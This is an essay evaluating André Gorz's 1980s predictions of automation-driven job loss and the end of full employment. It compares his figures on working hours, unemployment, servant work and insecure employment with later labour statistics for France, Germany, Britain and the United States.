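# André Gorz's 1980s predictions of automation and job loss, and how they turned out

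## What Gorz predicted in the 1980s

André Gorz (1923–2007) was an Austrian-French social philosopher and journalist. In the 1980s he argued that computers and robots would keep reducing the paid labour that rich economies need, and that full employment, with a job for nearly everyone who wants one, could not return. He came from a Jewish family that fled Nazi Austria for Switzerland. *L'écologie politique d'André Gorz* (Larrère, 2017) describes how he took Sartre's philosophy as a guide to remaking himself and later criticised capitalism and economic reasoning itself. Gorz settled in France in the late 1940s. According to *André Gorz* (Fourel and Gollain, 2014), he spent almost twenty years as an economic journalist at the *Nouvel Observateur* under the name Michel Bosquet and was very active, with Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, in the review *Les Temps Modernes*. "Gorz" was also a pen name.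 His legal name was Gerhard Horst, and he and his wife Dorine ended their lives together in September 2007, according to the obituary *La moral de la Historia* (2008).

Gorz's forecasts come mainly from three books: *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980, in English 1982), *Paths to Paradise* (1983, in English 1985) and *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988, in English 1989). Some of his firmest dates for what he predicted are in a 1986 article.

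### Unemployment and the microchip

Growth in the rich countries slowed after 1973 and unemployment climbed. Mandel (1985), in *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour*, put unemployment in the West at 35 million, up from 10 million around 1970. Over the same years, cheap chips brought computers and robots into factories and offices, which Gorz called the microelectronic revolution, and many people linked this change to the rise in unemployment. Granter and Aroles (2023), in *Crisis and Utopia*, point out that Gorz's prediction of mass unemployment was a common one in the government reports and popular books of the time.

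Forecasts of robots' effect on jobs varied widely. Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist who thought Gorz was badly wrong, cited an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that robots would remove between 4% and 8% of Western jobs by the 1990s. He also quoted a trade magazine whose industry sources expected robots to affect only a few tenths of 1% of employees by 1990. Forecasters had little evidence to work from because few robots were in use. By Mandel's figures, British manufacturing had 1.2 robots for every 20,000 wage earners in 1981, and Sweden, far ahead of every other country, had about 30.

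Gorz had come late to the idea. In *Le socialisme difficile* (1967), in a passage that Fourel and Gollain quote, he still expected production to "continue to be based primarily on human work" and work to remain people's primary activity, so socialists had to free people in their work by giving them control of it. By 1980 he had abandoned this view. He thought the division of labour had gone too far for workers to take control of the whole system of production, and that productivity was rising fast enough to let them escape much of it instead. Fourel and Gollain hesitate to call this a turning point, because they find its beginnings in his philosophical writing of the 1950s, but he had clearly reversed his view of how much work there would be.

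### The theses of 1980

Gorz set out the new position in nine theses, which form the preface to the second French edition of *Farewell*. The Spanish journal *Papeles* reprinted them as *Temas para una izquierda futura* (2020). He began by defining work as what someone does for another person, for a wage, at times and in ways the payer sets, and for a purpose the worker did not choose. A miner growing leeks behind his house is not working under this definition. Gorz used "abolition of work" to mean the shrinking of paid labour through automation, not an end to effort or to being useful, and he added that it would never be total.

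In his third thesis, Gorz wrote that the abolition of work was already under way and likely to speed up. He cited estimates from independent forecasting institutes that automation would remove four or five million jobs within ten years in each of the three main industrial countries of Western Europe, unless working hours and the purpose of work were thoroughly revised. He named neither the institutes nor the countries. If he meant West Germany, France and Britain, which each had very roughly 25 million people in work, the estimate comes to between a sixth and a fifth of all jobs. That is well above the OECD's figure, though the OECD counted only jobs lost to robots. Gorz's figure also leaves out any jobs created.

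Gorz argued that it had become "absolutely impossible to restore full employment by quantitative economic growth". "Keynes is dead", he concluded, referring to the economist whose followers relied on government spending and growth to keep people in work. He saw a society of unemployment already forming, with a growing mass of permanently jobless people, an aristocracy of protected workers, and between them temporary workers doing the least skilled and most unpleasant jobs.

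He used the term "non-class of non-workers" for people in casual, temporary or part-time work, or without work, who did not identify with a job or a class. In the body of the book he went further than in the theses. He wrote that most of the population already belonged to this insecure group, and in a passage that Granter and Aroles quote, he expected automation to eliminate most of their jobs "in the not too distant future".

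### From saved labour to servants

Over the decade, Gorz developed his argument that growth could not bring back full employment because output was growing while using less labour. If full-time work nevertheless stayed the norm, he argued, the workforce would split into secure and insecure parts, and the people shut out would end up selling personal services to those with good incomes.

Gorz's main example of labour saving was the typewriter maker Triumph-Adler. The firm was close to bankruptcy in 1982, with 9,000 German jobs at risk. A year later it had a sixth of the world market for electronic typewriters and could not keep up with orders. According to Gorz's 1986 article, published in Portuguese as *Quem Não Tiver Trabalho, Também Terá o Que Comer*, the firm had brought in robots and rebuilt its plants in the meantime. One line could now produce 38 models in any order, and a typewriter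 took two hours to make and pack. Some critics objected that building robots also creates jobs. Gorz answered that if building robots created as much work as the robots saved, they would not lower the wage bill. He gave a similar answer to people who expected the lost jobs to reappear in outside service firms, arguing that the manufacturer would then pay in fees what it had saved in wages.

This reasoning works better for one factory than for an economy. When typewriters get cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on other things, which someone has to make. The French economist Lionel Stoléru argued along these lines, and Gorz replied at length in *Critique of Economic Reason*. He pointed out that fast-food chains and home computers exist to save labour, so an economy that expands into such things will save even more. He also argued that ordinary earners won't pay an hour's wages or more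 for an hour of free time, so a service can sell widely only if it takes less labour than it replaces. A service that takes just as much can sell only to people who earn a good deal more than those who provide it. This argument covers only work that buyers could do themselves, so it doesn't apply to services such as surgery.

Part of Gorz's case against growth was that he expected output to rise by about 2% a year and labour productivity, the output per hour worked, by nearly twice that, so an economy could expand every year and still need fewer hours. In *Gegen die kapitalistische Rationalität*, an interview with Maischein and Jander from October 1983, he described a second mechanism. If employers cut pay along with hours, demand would fall, and firms would have no reason to invest their profits in anything except ever cheaper automation. Employment would then fall again, and Gorz saw no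 way out of this under capitalism.

Mandel accepted much of Gorz's arithmetic but rejected his conclusion. He too blamed unemployment on growth that had fallen behind productivity. But the number of employed wage earners had risen by 2.2% a year in the United States between 1973 and 1980 and slightly in France, and had fallen only slightly in Britain and West Germany. Mandel expected employed wage earners to make up 80% to 90% of the West's active population until the end of the century. He also thought automation would stall under capitalism because robots do not buy goods.

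When there is less work, it can be shared so that everyone still has some, and the workforce splits only if full-time jobs remain the norm. In *Paths to Paradise*, Gorz argued that this norm served to preserve relations of domination based on the work ethic and led "inevitably to a dualistic division of the active population" (English wording from For Work / Against Work's *Gorz Citations*). His later explanations were more practical. In 1986 he wrote that employers wanted a small permanent core and the freedom to hire and drop everyone else, and in 1988 he added that well-placed professionals were unwilling to give up any of their work or the power that came with it. In the 1986 article he also warned that 75% of the workforce might be insecure or marginal by about 2000. That matches the division into 25% secure, 25% peripheral and 50% marginal workers that Wolfgang Lecher, a German trade-union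 researcher, had found plausible the year before.

In *Paths to Paradise*, as Granter and Aroles quote it, Gorz pictured the rest trying to earn a living in "desperate, frenetic competition to sell domestic or sexual services" to a small group of well-paid people. By 1988 he was writing about servants' work, by which he meant paid services that buyers could do themselves and that save society no time overall.

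### Mass unemployment or shared time

Gorz was far more certain about the loss of work than about mass unemployment. He stated as fact that necessary labour, his term for the paid labour an economy needs to produce its goods and services, was already declining. He thought mass unemployment would follow if nobody shared out the remaining hours. He told Maischein and Jander that the only choice left was how to distribute the reduction.

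The theses use a simple calculation to illustrate work-sharing. If 800 people working 40 hours can do a job, so can 1,000 people working 32, provided that the workers are interchangeable. Gorz thought industry had standardised work enough for that, and he called employers' claims of a skills shortage a pretext.

In 1988 Gorz predicted that if countries kept their norms of full-time work, another 35% of the population would be unemployed by the early 2000s, on top of the 10% to 20% already without jobs. If they shared the work, everyone could have some, and the working year would fall from about 1,600 hours to about 1,000 within fifteen years. He proposed combining this planned cut in hours with an income for life, given in return for a quota of work, so that people would not lose pay when their hours fell.

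Granter and Aroles argue that Gorz was not a technological determinist, because he thought technology could help to free people from work without being the only cause of their freedom. That is a fair description of his views on how work would be shared, but he thought politics would have very little effect on how many hours of work there would be to share.

### Which claims can be tested

Eight of the claims Gorz made or passed on in these years are definite enough to check, at least in part.

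| Claim | Made | Due | Own or borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation removes 4–5 million jobs in each of Western Europe's three main industrial countries | 1980 | 1990 | Borrowed from unnamed institutes |
| Growth cannot restore full employment | 1980 | No date | Own |
| Automation eliminates most casual and temporary jobs as well | 1980 | "Not too distant future" | Own |
| People shut out of secure work sell personal services to the well paid | 1983 | No date | Own |
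| Goods production employs 10% of the US workforce, down from 16% | 1986 | About 2000 | Borrowed from American forecasts |
| 75% of the workforce is at risk of insecure or marginal work | 1986 | About 2000 | Partly borrowed from Lecher |
| Necessary labour falls by about a third | 1986 and 1988 | About 2003 | Own calculation |
| Another 35% are unemployed if full-time work stays the norm | 1988 | About 2003 | Own calculation |

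The claim about necessary labour is the easiest to check. The nearest statistic is total hours worked (the number of people employed times their average annual hours), which can be checked for a fall of about a third by 2003. Where Gorz borrowed a figure that proved wrong, the forecasters are responsible first, and then Gorz for building on it. The loss of four or five million jobs is harder to check, because an economy can lose that many to machines while adding more elsewhere, and employment totals will not show the loss.

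Gorz's prediction about growth and full employment is hard to judge because "full employment" has more than one meaning. It ordinarily means that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, which unemployment statistics can measure. In 1989 Gorz used a stricter sense, in which everyone works full time, all year, from leaving school to retirement. A country can have full employment in the ordinary sense without having it in his.

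Gorz's forecast of mass unemployment applies only where full-time work stayed the norm. His account would fit a country that cut hours and kept people employed, as well as one that kept long hours and had mass unemployment. Steady or growing total hours of work across an economy would count against it, because the amount of work to share would not be shrinking. His forecasts of insecurity and of servants could still come true in such an economy, since employers can make jobs precarious even when there is plenty of work.

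Gorz's proposals should not be counted as predictions. He wanted unions and parties to fight for a thousand-hour working year or a two-hour working day, and the fact that a country never adopted either does not make him a bad forecaster. He sometimes blurred the distinction himself. In 1986, he wrote that an average of 1,000 hours a year was becoming a tangible prospect for the start of the next century. The testable part of that claim is whether the amount of work would shrink enough to make such a year possible.

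## Did total work shrink and full employment end?

Gorz estimated how fast work was shrinking in a discussion paper for a conference of Christian trade unions in Brussels in December 1986. The paper became the appendix to *Critique of Economic Reason*. He wrote that productivity had risen since 1978 by 3% to 4% a year across the economy and by 5% to 6% in industry, while output had risen by only about 2% a year. He concluded that the economy needed about 2% less labour every year, which he calculated as 22% less in ten years and about a third less in fifteen. He based the choice he posed, between another 35% unemployed and a 1,000-hour working year, on these figures.

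He thought these figures were cautious. He expected robots and information technology to save labour faster before the end of the century, and he cited a German trade-union estimate that firms were using only 5% of the new technology that would be available by 2000.

### Checking his sums

The forecast depends on a simple relation:

growth of total hours = growth of output − growth of labour productivity

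If output grows by 2% a year and productivity by 4%, total hours fall by about 2%. If productivity grows by 3%, they fall by 1%. Gorz's premises therefore supported a fall of 1% to 2% a year, the range he gave in a note elsewhere in the book. He used 2% for the forecast.

He also seems to have compounded the 2% annual fall the wrong way. Falling by 2% a year, work would shrink by 18% in ten years and 26% in fifteen, but Gorz gave 22% and a third. His numbers match 2% annual growth, which adds 22% in ten years and 35% in fifteen. At 1% a year, the fall over fifteen years would be just 14%.

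The mistake matters most for unemployment. If 80% to 90% of the workforce have jobs and 26% of those jobs disappear, unemployment rises by 21 to 24 percentage points, not 35. The 1,000-hour year still holds after the correction, because sharing the remaining 74% of the work among everyone, including the 10% to 20% who had been unemployed, gives each person about 950 to 1,060 hours.

### What happened to total hours

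Even the corrected forecast of a 2% annual fall in work was far off. Total hours worked in France rose from 36.9 billion in 1986 to 40.1 billion in 2001, whereas a 2% annual fall would have left 27.3 billion. The actual totals are the headcounts in FRED's *Number of Persons Engaged for France* (2026) multiplied by the hours in FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for France* (2026). FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, takes these figures from the Penn World Table, an academic database.

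The German totals come from the same calculation, using FRED's *Number of Persons Engaged for Germany* (2026) and *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for Germany* (2026). For Britain and the United States, the headcounts come from FRED's *Number of Persons Engaged for United Kingdom* (2021) and *Number of Persons Engaged for United States* (2026). Hours per worker come from OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute. Because the table has only every fifth year before 2015, the British and American comparisons start in 1985. They are also a little rougher because they mix two sources.

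| Country | Fifteen years | People employed | Hours per worker | Total hours | Total hours, start to latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1986–2001 | +16% | −6% | +9% | +23% (2023) |
| Germany | 1986–2001 | +3% | −12% | −10% | −5% (2023) |
| Britain | 1985–2000 | +12% | −5% | +6% | +26% (2019) |
| United States | 1985–2000 | +24% | 0% | +24% | +43% (2023) |

Germany is the only one of the four where total hours fell, and reunification explains part of that. The 1986 figure of 39 million workers must include East Germany, where much of industry closed after 1990. Employment across the whole country fell by 1.9 million between 1989 and 1993. Total hours continued to fall gradually until 2005, when they were 12% below their 1986 level, and then recovered as employment grew by more than six million.

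Gorz's borrowed estimate from 1980, that four or five million jobs would be lost in each of three countries, was also a poor guide to employment. The number of people in work rose by more than a million in each of France, Germany and Britain between 1980 and 1990. Machines may still have removed millions of jobs, but other jobs more than replaced them.

Unemployment was a serious problem in these years, but it never came close to the total of 45% to 55% that Gorz expected if full-time work stayed the norm. After 1986, the official annual rate peaked at roughly 10% to 12% in each of the four countries. By 2024 it was about 7% in France, about 4% in Britain and the United States, and lower still in Germany.

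Official unemployment leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so the share of all adults with a job is a useful check. In Germany it fell from 56.4% in 1991 to 53.4% in 2001, according to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for Germany* (2026). In Britain it rose from 56.7% to 58.1% over the same decade, according to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for the United Kingdom* (2025). Ageing accounts for some of the German decline, and three percentage points is far less than a third of the workforce.

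Employment has kept growing since. Germany had 46.1 million people in work in 2024, according to Bundesbank figures on DBnomics. The number of employees reached 25.3 million in France in 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), and 29.6 million in Britain, according to FRED's equivalent series for Britain. The French and British figures leave out the self-employed.

### Why the forecast looked reasonable

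Total hours worked in France fell by 19% between 1955 and 1985. In the first half of the 1980s they were falling by 1.8% a year, almost exactly the rate Gorz projected. But he made his forecast just after the decline had ended. Between 1950 and 2023, total hours were lowest in 1985, and by 2023 the French were doing about as many hours of paid work as in 1955.

The fall in total hours worked in the early 1980s was also poor evidence that the economy needed fewer workers. The number of people employed in France barely changed between 1980 and 1985, so nearly all of the fall came from shorter hours. The largest yearly drop, 72 hours per worker, came in 1982, when the government cut the legal week to 39 hours and added a fifth week of paid holiday. Gorz attributed the fall to technology, but it was partly the result of this political decision.

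His favourite example has a similar weakness. In *Revenu et emploi*, a May 1987 article for *Alternatives économiques*, he pointed out that West Germany's market output had tripled in thirty years while its total hours had fallen by 27%. He forecast a further fall of 30% to 40% in the next fifteen to twenty years. The earlier fall was only about 1% a year, so he expected the pace to roughly double. Hours per German worker also fell by 27% between 1955 and 1985 in FRED's figures, which include the East. West Germany had very little unemployment through much of that period, because the working year shrank as productivity grew. This supports Gorz's case that a society can share out saved labour, but it is weak evidence that a society was about to run short of work.

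### Where the working year got shorter

Gorz's 1,000-hour year remained far off everywhere. Between 1985 and 2024, according to JILPT, the average worker's year fell from 1,666 hours to 1,331 in Germany and from 1,654 to 1,491 in France. It fell less in Britain, from 1,613 to 1,512, and in the United States, from 1,882 to 1,796. In Sweden it rose slightly. The OECD warns against comparing levels between countries because countries measure hours differently, but the trends within each country are usable. At the same pace, Germany would reach 1,000 hours in the early 2060s.

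The working year shrank faster before Gorz wrote than afterwards. Bouvier and Diallo (2010), in *Soixante ans de réduction du temps de travail dans le monde*, found that it had fallen by about 25% since 1950 across ten rich countries. The fall came first from people leaving self-employment for wage work, then from shorter years for full-time employees, and later also from part-time jobs. Evans, Lippoldt and Marianna, in *Réduction du temps de travail*, observed that the fall had since slowed and had reversed in some countries. Where it continued, they credited legislation, as in France and Japan, or hard bargaining between unions and employers, as in Germany. Productivity growth makes a shorter year possible, but this evidence suggests that it rarely leads to one without a law or an agreement.

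France came closest to trying what Gorz wanted. The Aubry laws of 1998 and 2000 cut the legal working week by 10%, from 39 hours to 35. Average annual hours per worker fell by about 5%, from 1,565 in 1998 to 1,490 in 2002, and had partly recovered by 2005. Raffin and Yildiz (2019), in *Depuis 1975, le temps de travail annuel a baissé de 350 heures*, also find that French hours stopped falling in the mid-2000s, and that full-time employees gained most from the earlier decline.

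Employment in France rose by 1.75 million between 1998 and 2002, but only some of this was due to the laws that shortened the working week. Total hours grew by 2% over the same period, so France was sharing out a growing amount of work, not the shrinking amount Gorz had described. Government statisticians' best-known estimate is that the shorter week created about 350,000 jobs, a fifth of the increase. Any such figure is uncertain. An expert witness told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that firms had chosen whether to use the laws' schemes. The firms that used them differed from the others from the start, which makes before-and-after comparisons extremely difficult.

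Germany cut its average hours further than France without a national 35-hour law, but less evenly. Rexecode's *La durée effective du travail et sa quantité en France* (2025) puts the average full-time employee's hours in 2024 at 1,785 in Germany and 1,664 in France. The average German worker still works less than the average French one, largely because Germany has many part-time jobs. Gorz wanted everyone to work fewer hours and keep their income, whereas in Germany a large group, most of them women, work short hours for part-time pay.

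Average working time can fall because full-timers work fewer hours, not only because more people work part-time. Dauvin (2026) finds in *Travaille-t-on moins par semaine depuis dix ans* that shorter full-time hours were the main reason it fell in the Netherlands and Belgium between 2014 and 2024. Working time also fell in the European Union as a whole over that period, but it hardly changed in France.

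### Which assumption failed

Total hours worked in France rose by about 0.6% a year between 1986 and 2001 because output grew faster than productivity. Gorz had expected output to grow 2 percentage points slower than productivity. Output grew by roughly 2.5% a year, a little above his assumption, so his main error was about productivity, which grew by about 2% a year rather than the 3% to 4% he expected. In the United States, productivity grew at a similar rate but output grew by more than 3% a year, so total hours rose much faster than in France. Gorz expected robots and computers to accelerate productivity growth, but in France it fell below 1% a year in the two decades after 2001.

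The economic historian Aaron Benanav makes a broader version of this point in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He agrees with writers on automation that the demand for labour has been weak for decades, but he blames slow output growth, which he traces to overcapacity in world manufacturing. If technology were the main cause, productivity growth should have sped up, but it slowed down.

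Gorz's figures fit Benanav's explanation better than they fit Gorz's. If West German output tripled in thirty years while hours worked fell by 27%, productivity grew by about 4.7% a year. Gorz reported productivity growth of 3% to 4% a year after 1978, so labour saving had, if anything, slowed after the microchip arrived. The gap between productivity growth and output growth widened because output growth slowed much more, from about 3.7% a year to 2%. Mandel made much the same argument in 1985, when he blamed unemployment on economic growth falling behind productivity growth.

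Benanav's argument explains why jobs were scarce in the 1980s better than it explains the later growth in hours. Women's entry into paid work was very important to that growth. About half of French women of working age had a job in the mid-1980s, and about two thirds do now. Most of the millions of extra people looking for work found jobs, and their spending helped to employ others, whereas Gorz's premises implied that they would make unemployment much worse.

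Their entry also exposes a gap in Gorz's reply to Stoléru, which was that services such as fast food take less labour than they replace. Even if he was right, the labour they replace may have been unpaid. If a restaurant uses twenty minutes of paid work to replace an hour of unpaid cooking at home, society saves forty minutes of labour, but paid work rises by twenty minutes. An economy can save labour in this way for decades while its total paid hours keep growing.

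Gorz had already offered a reason why hours might not appear to fall as he forecast. In the note where he gave the range of 1% to 2%, he wrote that "various artificial means" concealed part of the decrease, notably the growth of servants' jobs and other paid work that he thought had no economic rationale. For his forecast for France to hold, such work would have to account for almost a third of all hours in 2001. Gorz guessed that personal services employed something over 14% of American workers in 1986. Some of the growth in service jobs may well be of the kind he disliked, but not nearly enough to conceal a fall of this size.

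### A stricter meaning of full employment

In *A land of Cockayne*, a 1989 *New Statesman* interview, Keane asked Gorz whether full employment was still an impossible goal. Gorz answered that it "most definitely" was, in his strict sense of lifelong full-time work for everyone. He argued that stimulating investment would not bring it back, because firms had to invest in labour-saving technology. Refusing to invest, he said, would price a country out of the world market and make matters worse. He wanted to spread the necessary work so that everyone could work three days a week or thirty weeks a year.

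By this definition, Gorz is right that full employment has not returned, but no Western country had ever had it, so growth could not "restore" it. Even in the boom years of the 1960s, which people remember as a time of full employment, a large share of married women had no paid job. The Keynesians whom Gorz dismissed in 1980 had promised work for those who wanted it, not a lifetime of full-time work for every adult. The stricter definition makes his claim almost impossible to refute, but also much less alarming. It also doesn't make his 1986 forecast more accurate, because that forecast was about how many people would be unemployed.

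The German figures give some support to the stricter claim. If every German worker in 2023 had worked the hours that were normal in 1986, 37 million people, fewer than had jobs in 1986, could have done the work that 46 million did. By this rough measure, shorter hours account for nine million German jobs, although employers might have wanted a different amount of work if hours had stayed long. The same calculation for France gives 28 million people, 2.5 million fewer than had jobs in 2023 but over five million more than in 1986.

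Gorz maintained his predictions as employment grew. In *Mutation technique et changement culturel* (1995), he argued that jobs were disappearing at an accelerating rate and that this was ending the society based on wage labour. France had over a million more people in work that year than in 1986. In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* (1997), he wrote that the new form of industry "abolishes work" and wage labour with it, and was tending to reduce the share of the workforce making all material goods to 2%. He gave no date for this, but manufacturing alone still employs about a tenth of French workers.

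The sociologist Robert Castel, who admired Gorz as a man, quotes the 1997 passage in *Salariat ou revenu d'existence*, an essay criticising Gorz's ideas about work. Castel credits Gorz with seeing early how mass unemployment and insecurity were damaging work, but thinks he extrapolated from a real deterioration to the disappearance of work itself. Castel writes that nobody is entitled to say that work has been "abolished".

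As evidence, Castel cites the economist Denis Clerc and the sociologist Dominique Méda, who found that the number of jobs in the European Union grew by 16% between 1997 and 2007. He says France gained nearly a million jobs, or 17%, but the two French figures are inconsistent, because a million jobs was only about 4% of French employment in 1997. According to FRED, the increase was 3.1 million, or 13%. Employment grew by 11% in Britain and 5% in Germany over the same decade, so the 16% figure for the whole Union can be right only if employment grew much faster elsewhere, as it did in Spain. Castel's point still holds with the corrected numbers. Two million of the new French jobs came in the first four years after Gorz wrote that work was being abolished.

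## Did work become insecure and servile?

Employment kept growing, so Stoléru was closer to the truth than Gorz about the number of jobs. In *Le Monde* in October 1986, he had described unemployment as a shift of activity rather than the abolition of jobs, because the money that machines save can pay people to do other work, for example in leisure. But Gorz's reply in *Critique of Economic Reason* also addressed the kind of jobs these would be. He argued that new services that did not themselves save labour would be servant work, which well-paid people buy from poorly paid people.

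### The price of an hour

A consultant who takes home €40 an hour can hire a cleaner for two hours at €16 an hour. The €32 bill equals 48 minutes of the consultant's pay, so the consultant gains an hour and twelve minutes. Society saves no time, because the consultant would have spent the same two hours cleaning. The cleaner would gain nothing by hiring another cleaner at the same rate, because two hours of cleaning would cost two hours' pay. Gorz compared that arrangement to two mothers paying each other to look after each other's children. He concluded that personal services can expand only where inequality is growing.

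The example needs a gap between the two wages, but the gap does not have to widen. Demand for cleaners can also rise because in more couples both partners work and have little spare time, or because the government pays part of the bill.

An economist might add that the consultant can spend the extra time consulting, which buyers value more than cleaning. Gorz's answer was that a servant's job keeps the person doing it from developing more advanced skills, and that well-paid people are not productive and irreplaceable every minute of the day. His point about skills is fair for a graduate who irons shirts for a living, but weaker for someone who would otherwise have no job.

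Edmond Maire, who led the French trade union CFDT, made a case similar to Stoléru's. He expected automation to make goods cheaper and leave households with money for neighbourhood services. Gorz objected that only people who kept well-paid, permanent jobs would have this extra money. But cheaper goods also help low-paid workers, such as cleaners, who buy them.

### Health, education and care

Gorz's reply to Stoléru doesn't fit hospitals and schools well, and he treated them separately. In his scheme, work is economically rational if it creates something useful, for sale, in public, in a measurable time and as productively as possible. He thought servant work created nothing useful, because the clients could do it just as well themselves. Nursing and teaching are useful, but he thought nobody could measure their productivity sensibly. French family doctors, for instance, earned a fee for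 each treatment and could raise their output by seeing more patients an hour, but they would then replace examinations and advice with tests and prescriptions.

If productivity in care is hard to raise, a health service can absorb money and workers for decades. Patients do not need to earn more than the nurse, because taxes or insurance spread the cost. Stoléru's mechanism can therefore create jobs that neither save labour nor turn anyone into a servant, and it has created many of them. Private health and education employers accounted for about 9% of American payroll jobs in 1985 and about 17% in 2024.

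Gorz hoped instead that once paid work took only twenty to thirty hours a week, neighbours and volunteers would take over part of the care of the old and the sick. He also warned against treating home care as a source of low-paid, part-time jobs for young people with nothing better to do. Events have been closer to his warning than to his hope, since home care is still badly paid in both France and the United States.

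### How many servants?

In the mid-1980s, services of all kinds employed about seven in ten American workers and six in ten French workers. They now employ about eight in ten in both countries. Most of these people work in places such as hospitals, schools, shops, banks and government offices, in jobs quite unlike those of Gorz's servants.

The jobs closest to his description are in food service, cleaning, childcare, home health care and security. The share of American working hours spent in such service jobs rose by 30% between 1980 and 2005. The rise was sharpest among people without a college education, many of whom would once have worked on production lines or in clerical jobs. Computers probably explain part of this, because routine factory and office tasks were among the easiest to automate. Gorz was right that automation could push people out of middling jobs and into worse-paid services,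 though it did not reduce total work.

Gorz's guess that personal services employed more than 14% of American workers looks too high. He compared it with British censuses from 1851 to 1911, in which domestic and personal servants made up 14% of the working population. In the mid-1980s, all service occupations, including police officers and hospital orderlies, employed about 13% of American workers, and only about 1% of American workers were in private households.

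Gorz's category of servants was broader than the official one and included street sellers, delivery workers and fast-food staff. Yet elsewhere in the same book, fast-food chains are his example of a service that saves labour. Fast-food staff do not fit his own definition of servants, because one cook feeds many customers, many of whom earn no more than the cook.

Servant work in Gorz's sense cannot be counted exactly, because whether a task qualifies depends on the client. He would class cleaning a house as care if the client is disabled, but as servant work if the client is healthy and idle. Employment statistics do not record which clients could have done the cleaning themselves.

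France has subsidised both kinds. Gorz noted in the 1980s that a minister for social affairs had suggested tax incentives for hiring domestic servants. In 1991, a Socialist government introduced a tax reduction worth half of what a household spent on help at home, up to a ceiling. Since 2017 it has been a tax credit, which the state pays even to households that owe no income tax. It costs more than €6 billion a year.

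With the credit, the consultant's two hours of cleaning cost €16, or 24 minutes' pay, instead of €32. Someone who earns €16 an hour gains too, because an hour's pay buys two hours of housework. The subsidy removes Gorz's condition that the buyer must earn more than the servant, although other taxpayers cover the difference. A little over a million people in France, roughly 4% of the workforce, provide personal services to households, and many of them work part-time. Much of their work is caring for old people and small children. The French state did promote servant work, as Gorz feared, but it remains a small part of French employment.

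### Who belongs to the secure core?

Gorz expected insecurity to spread far beyond servants. He took his figures from Lecher, who thought firms were building two kinds of flexibility. Core employees would retrain and change posts when the firm needed it, in return for job security. Firms would adjust the number of other workers as demand rose and fell.

Lecher's forecast for the 1990s appears twice in Gorz's book, and the two versions disagree about the middle group.

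| Share of workforce | In the chapter on the ideology of work | In the appendix for trade unionists |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Stable core | Skilled, permanent jobs in large firms |
| 25% | Stable jobs on the periphery | Insecure, unskilled and badly paid jobs |
| 50% | Insecure and occasional work | Unemployed, semi-unemployed or marginal |
| Total insecure | 50% | 75% |

The disagreement may come from two ideas of security. In the first version, the middle group has permanent jobs, but its members have few skills and firms can easily replace them from among the unemployed. They are formally secure but have little bargaining power. Still, counting this group as insecure raises the forecast of insecure workers from half the workforce to three quarters.

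Gorz cited Britain, where the number of people in temporary work, part-time work or odd jobs had risen from just under seven million in 1981 to eight million in 1985. He wrote that adding the unemployed gave a total not far from 50%, but Britain had a little over three million unemployed, so the total was closer to 40% of the labour force. He also counted every part-timer as insecure, even though he reported, with approval, that most people's ideal was for both partners in a couple to work part-time. Part-time work is a problem when the worker wants more hours or cannot live on the pay, and his British figure did not separate those cases from the rest.

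Gorz also cited Volkswagen's most automated factory, where two German sociologists had found at most a thousand of the new multi-skilled workers in a workforce of a hundred thousand. He treated this evidence about skill as evidence about job security. In 1993, when Volkswagen had about 30,000 more workers than it needed, the company and the union agreed to cut the working week to 28.8 hours instead of dismissing them. Ordinary Volkswagen workers had a good deal of protection, and they kept it by sharing work much as Gorz recommended, though they lost some pay.

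### What counts as insecure

OECD and Eurostat data show that temporary work spread widely in some countries and hardly at all in others. In France, the share of employees on temporary contracts rose from about 5% in the mid-1980s to about 15% now. Italy saw a similar rise. The German share rose only from about 10% to 12%, and the British share has mostly stayed between 5% and 7%. By this measure, Lecher's forecast of 50% was far too high for all four countries.

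The figure rises to roughly 40% across the European Union, and to more than half in the Netherlands, if it covers all non-standard employment, which also counts part-timers and the self-employed. Granter and Aroles use a broad count of this kind when they call Gorz's 50% "not far off" contemporary estimates for Europe. But most Dutch part-timers do not want a full-time job, and the self-employed include prosperous dentists as well as couriers who depend on a single company. Granter and Aroles also write that Gorz had retreated from his 1980 claim that the majority were insecure, but this is true only of the version in which the middle group has stable jobs.

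A permanent contract can also be insecure. Very few American employees have temporary contracts, largely because their employers don't need an end date to dismiss them. In government surveys, the share of American workers who did not expect their jobs to last was 4.9% in 1995 and 4.3% in 2023. These figures show no sign of a growing mass of casual workers, but they don't measure how easily everyone else could lose a job.

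Gorz's description fits young people best. He wrote that 51% of the French workforce aged 18 to 24 was unemployed or doing odd jobs. Today, more than half of French employees under 25 have temporary contracts, although many of these employees are apprentices. Among employees aged 25 to 54, about one in eight has a temporary contract. Most young people get a permanent job eventually, but they wait longer for it than their parents did.

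French hiring also resembles Lecher's split on a smaller scale. About three quarters of people in work are permanent employees or civil servants, yet about two thirds of new contracts last less than a month. A limited group of workers signs one short contract after another, often with the same employer, while most workers stay in the same job.

Job tenure, the time people have spent with their current employer, shows little sign of a general collapse either. Average tenure in France and Germany has stayed at around ten or eleven years since the early 1990s. In the United States, the median rose from 3.5 years in 1983 to 4.6 in 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2014). The share of US employees aged 25 and over who had been with their employer for at least ten years was 30% in January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer*), only slightly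 less than in 1983.

In the United States, median job tenure among men aged 45 to 54 fell from almost thirteen years in 1983 to about eight in 2014. The overall median still rose, partly because women stayed in their jobs longer and partly because the workforce aged. Tenure varies greatly with age. In 2022, 78.5% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been in their job for a year or less, compared with 11.2% of those aged 65 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one-third of wage and salary workers had 10 or more years* (2022).

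Long tenure may also mean that people are afraid to change jobs. Median job tenure in the United States fell to 3.9 years in 2024 and recovered to 4.1 in 2026, but employers hired less and workers quit less often in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026).

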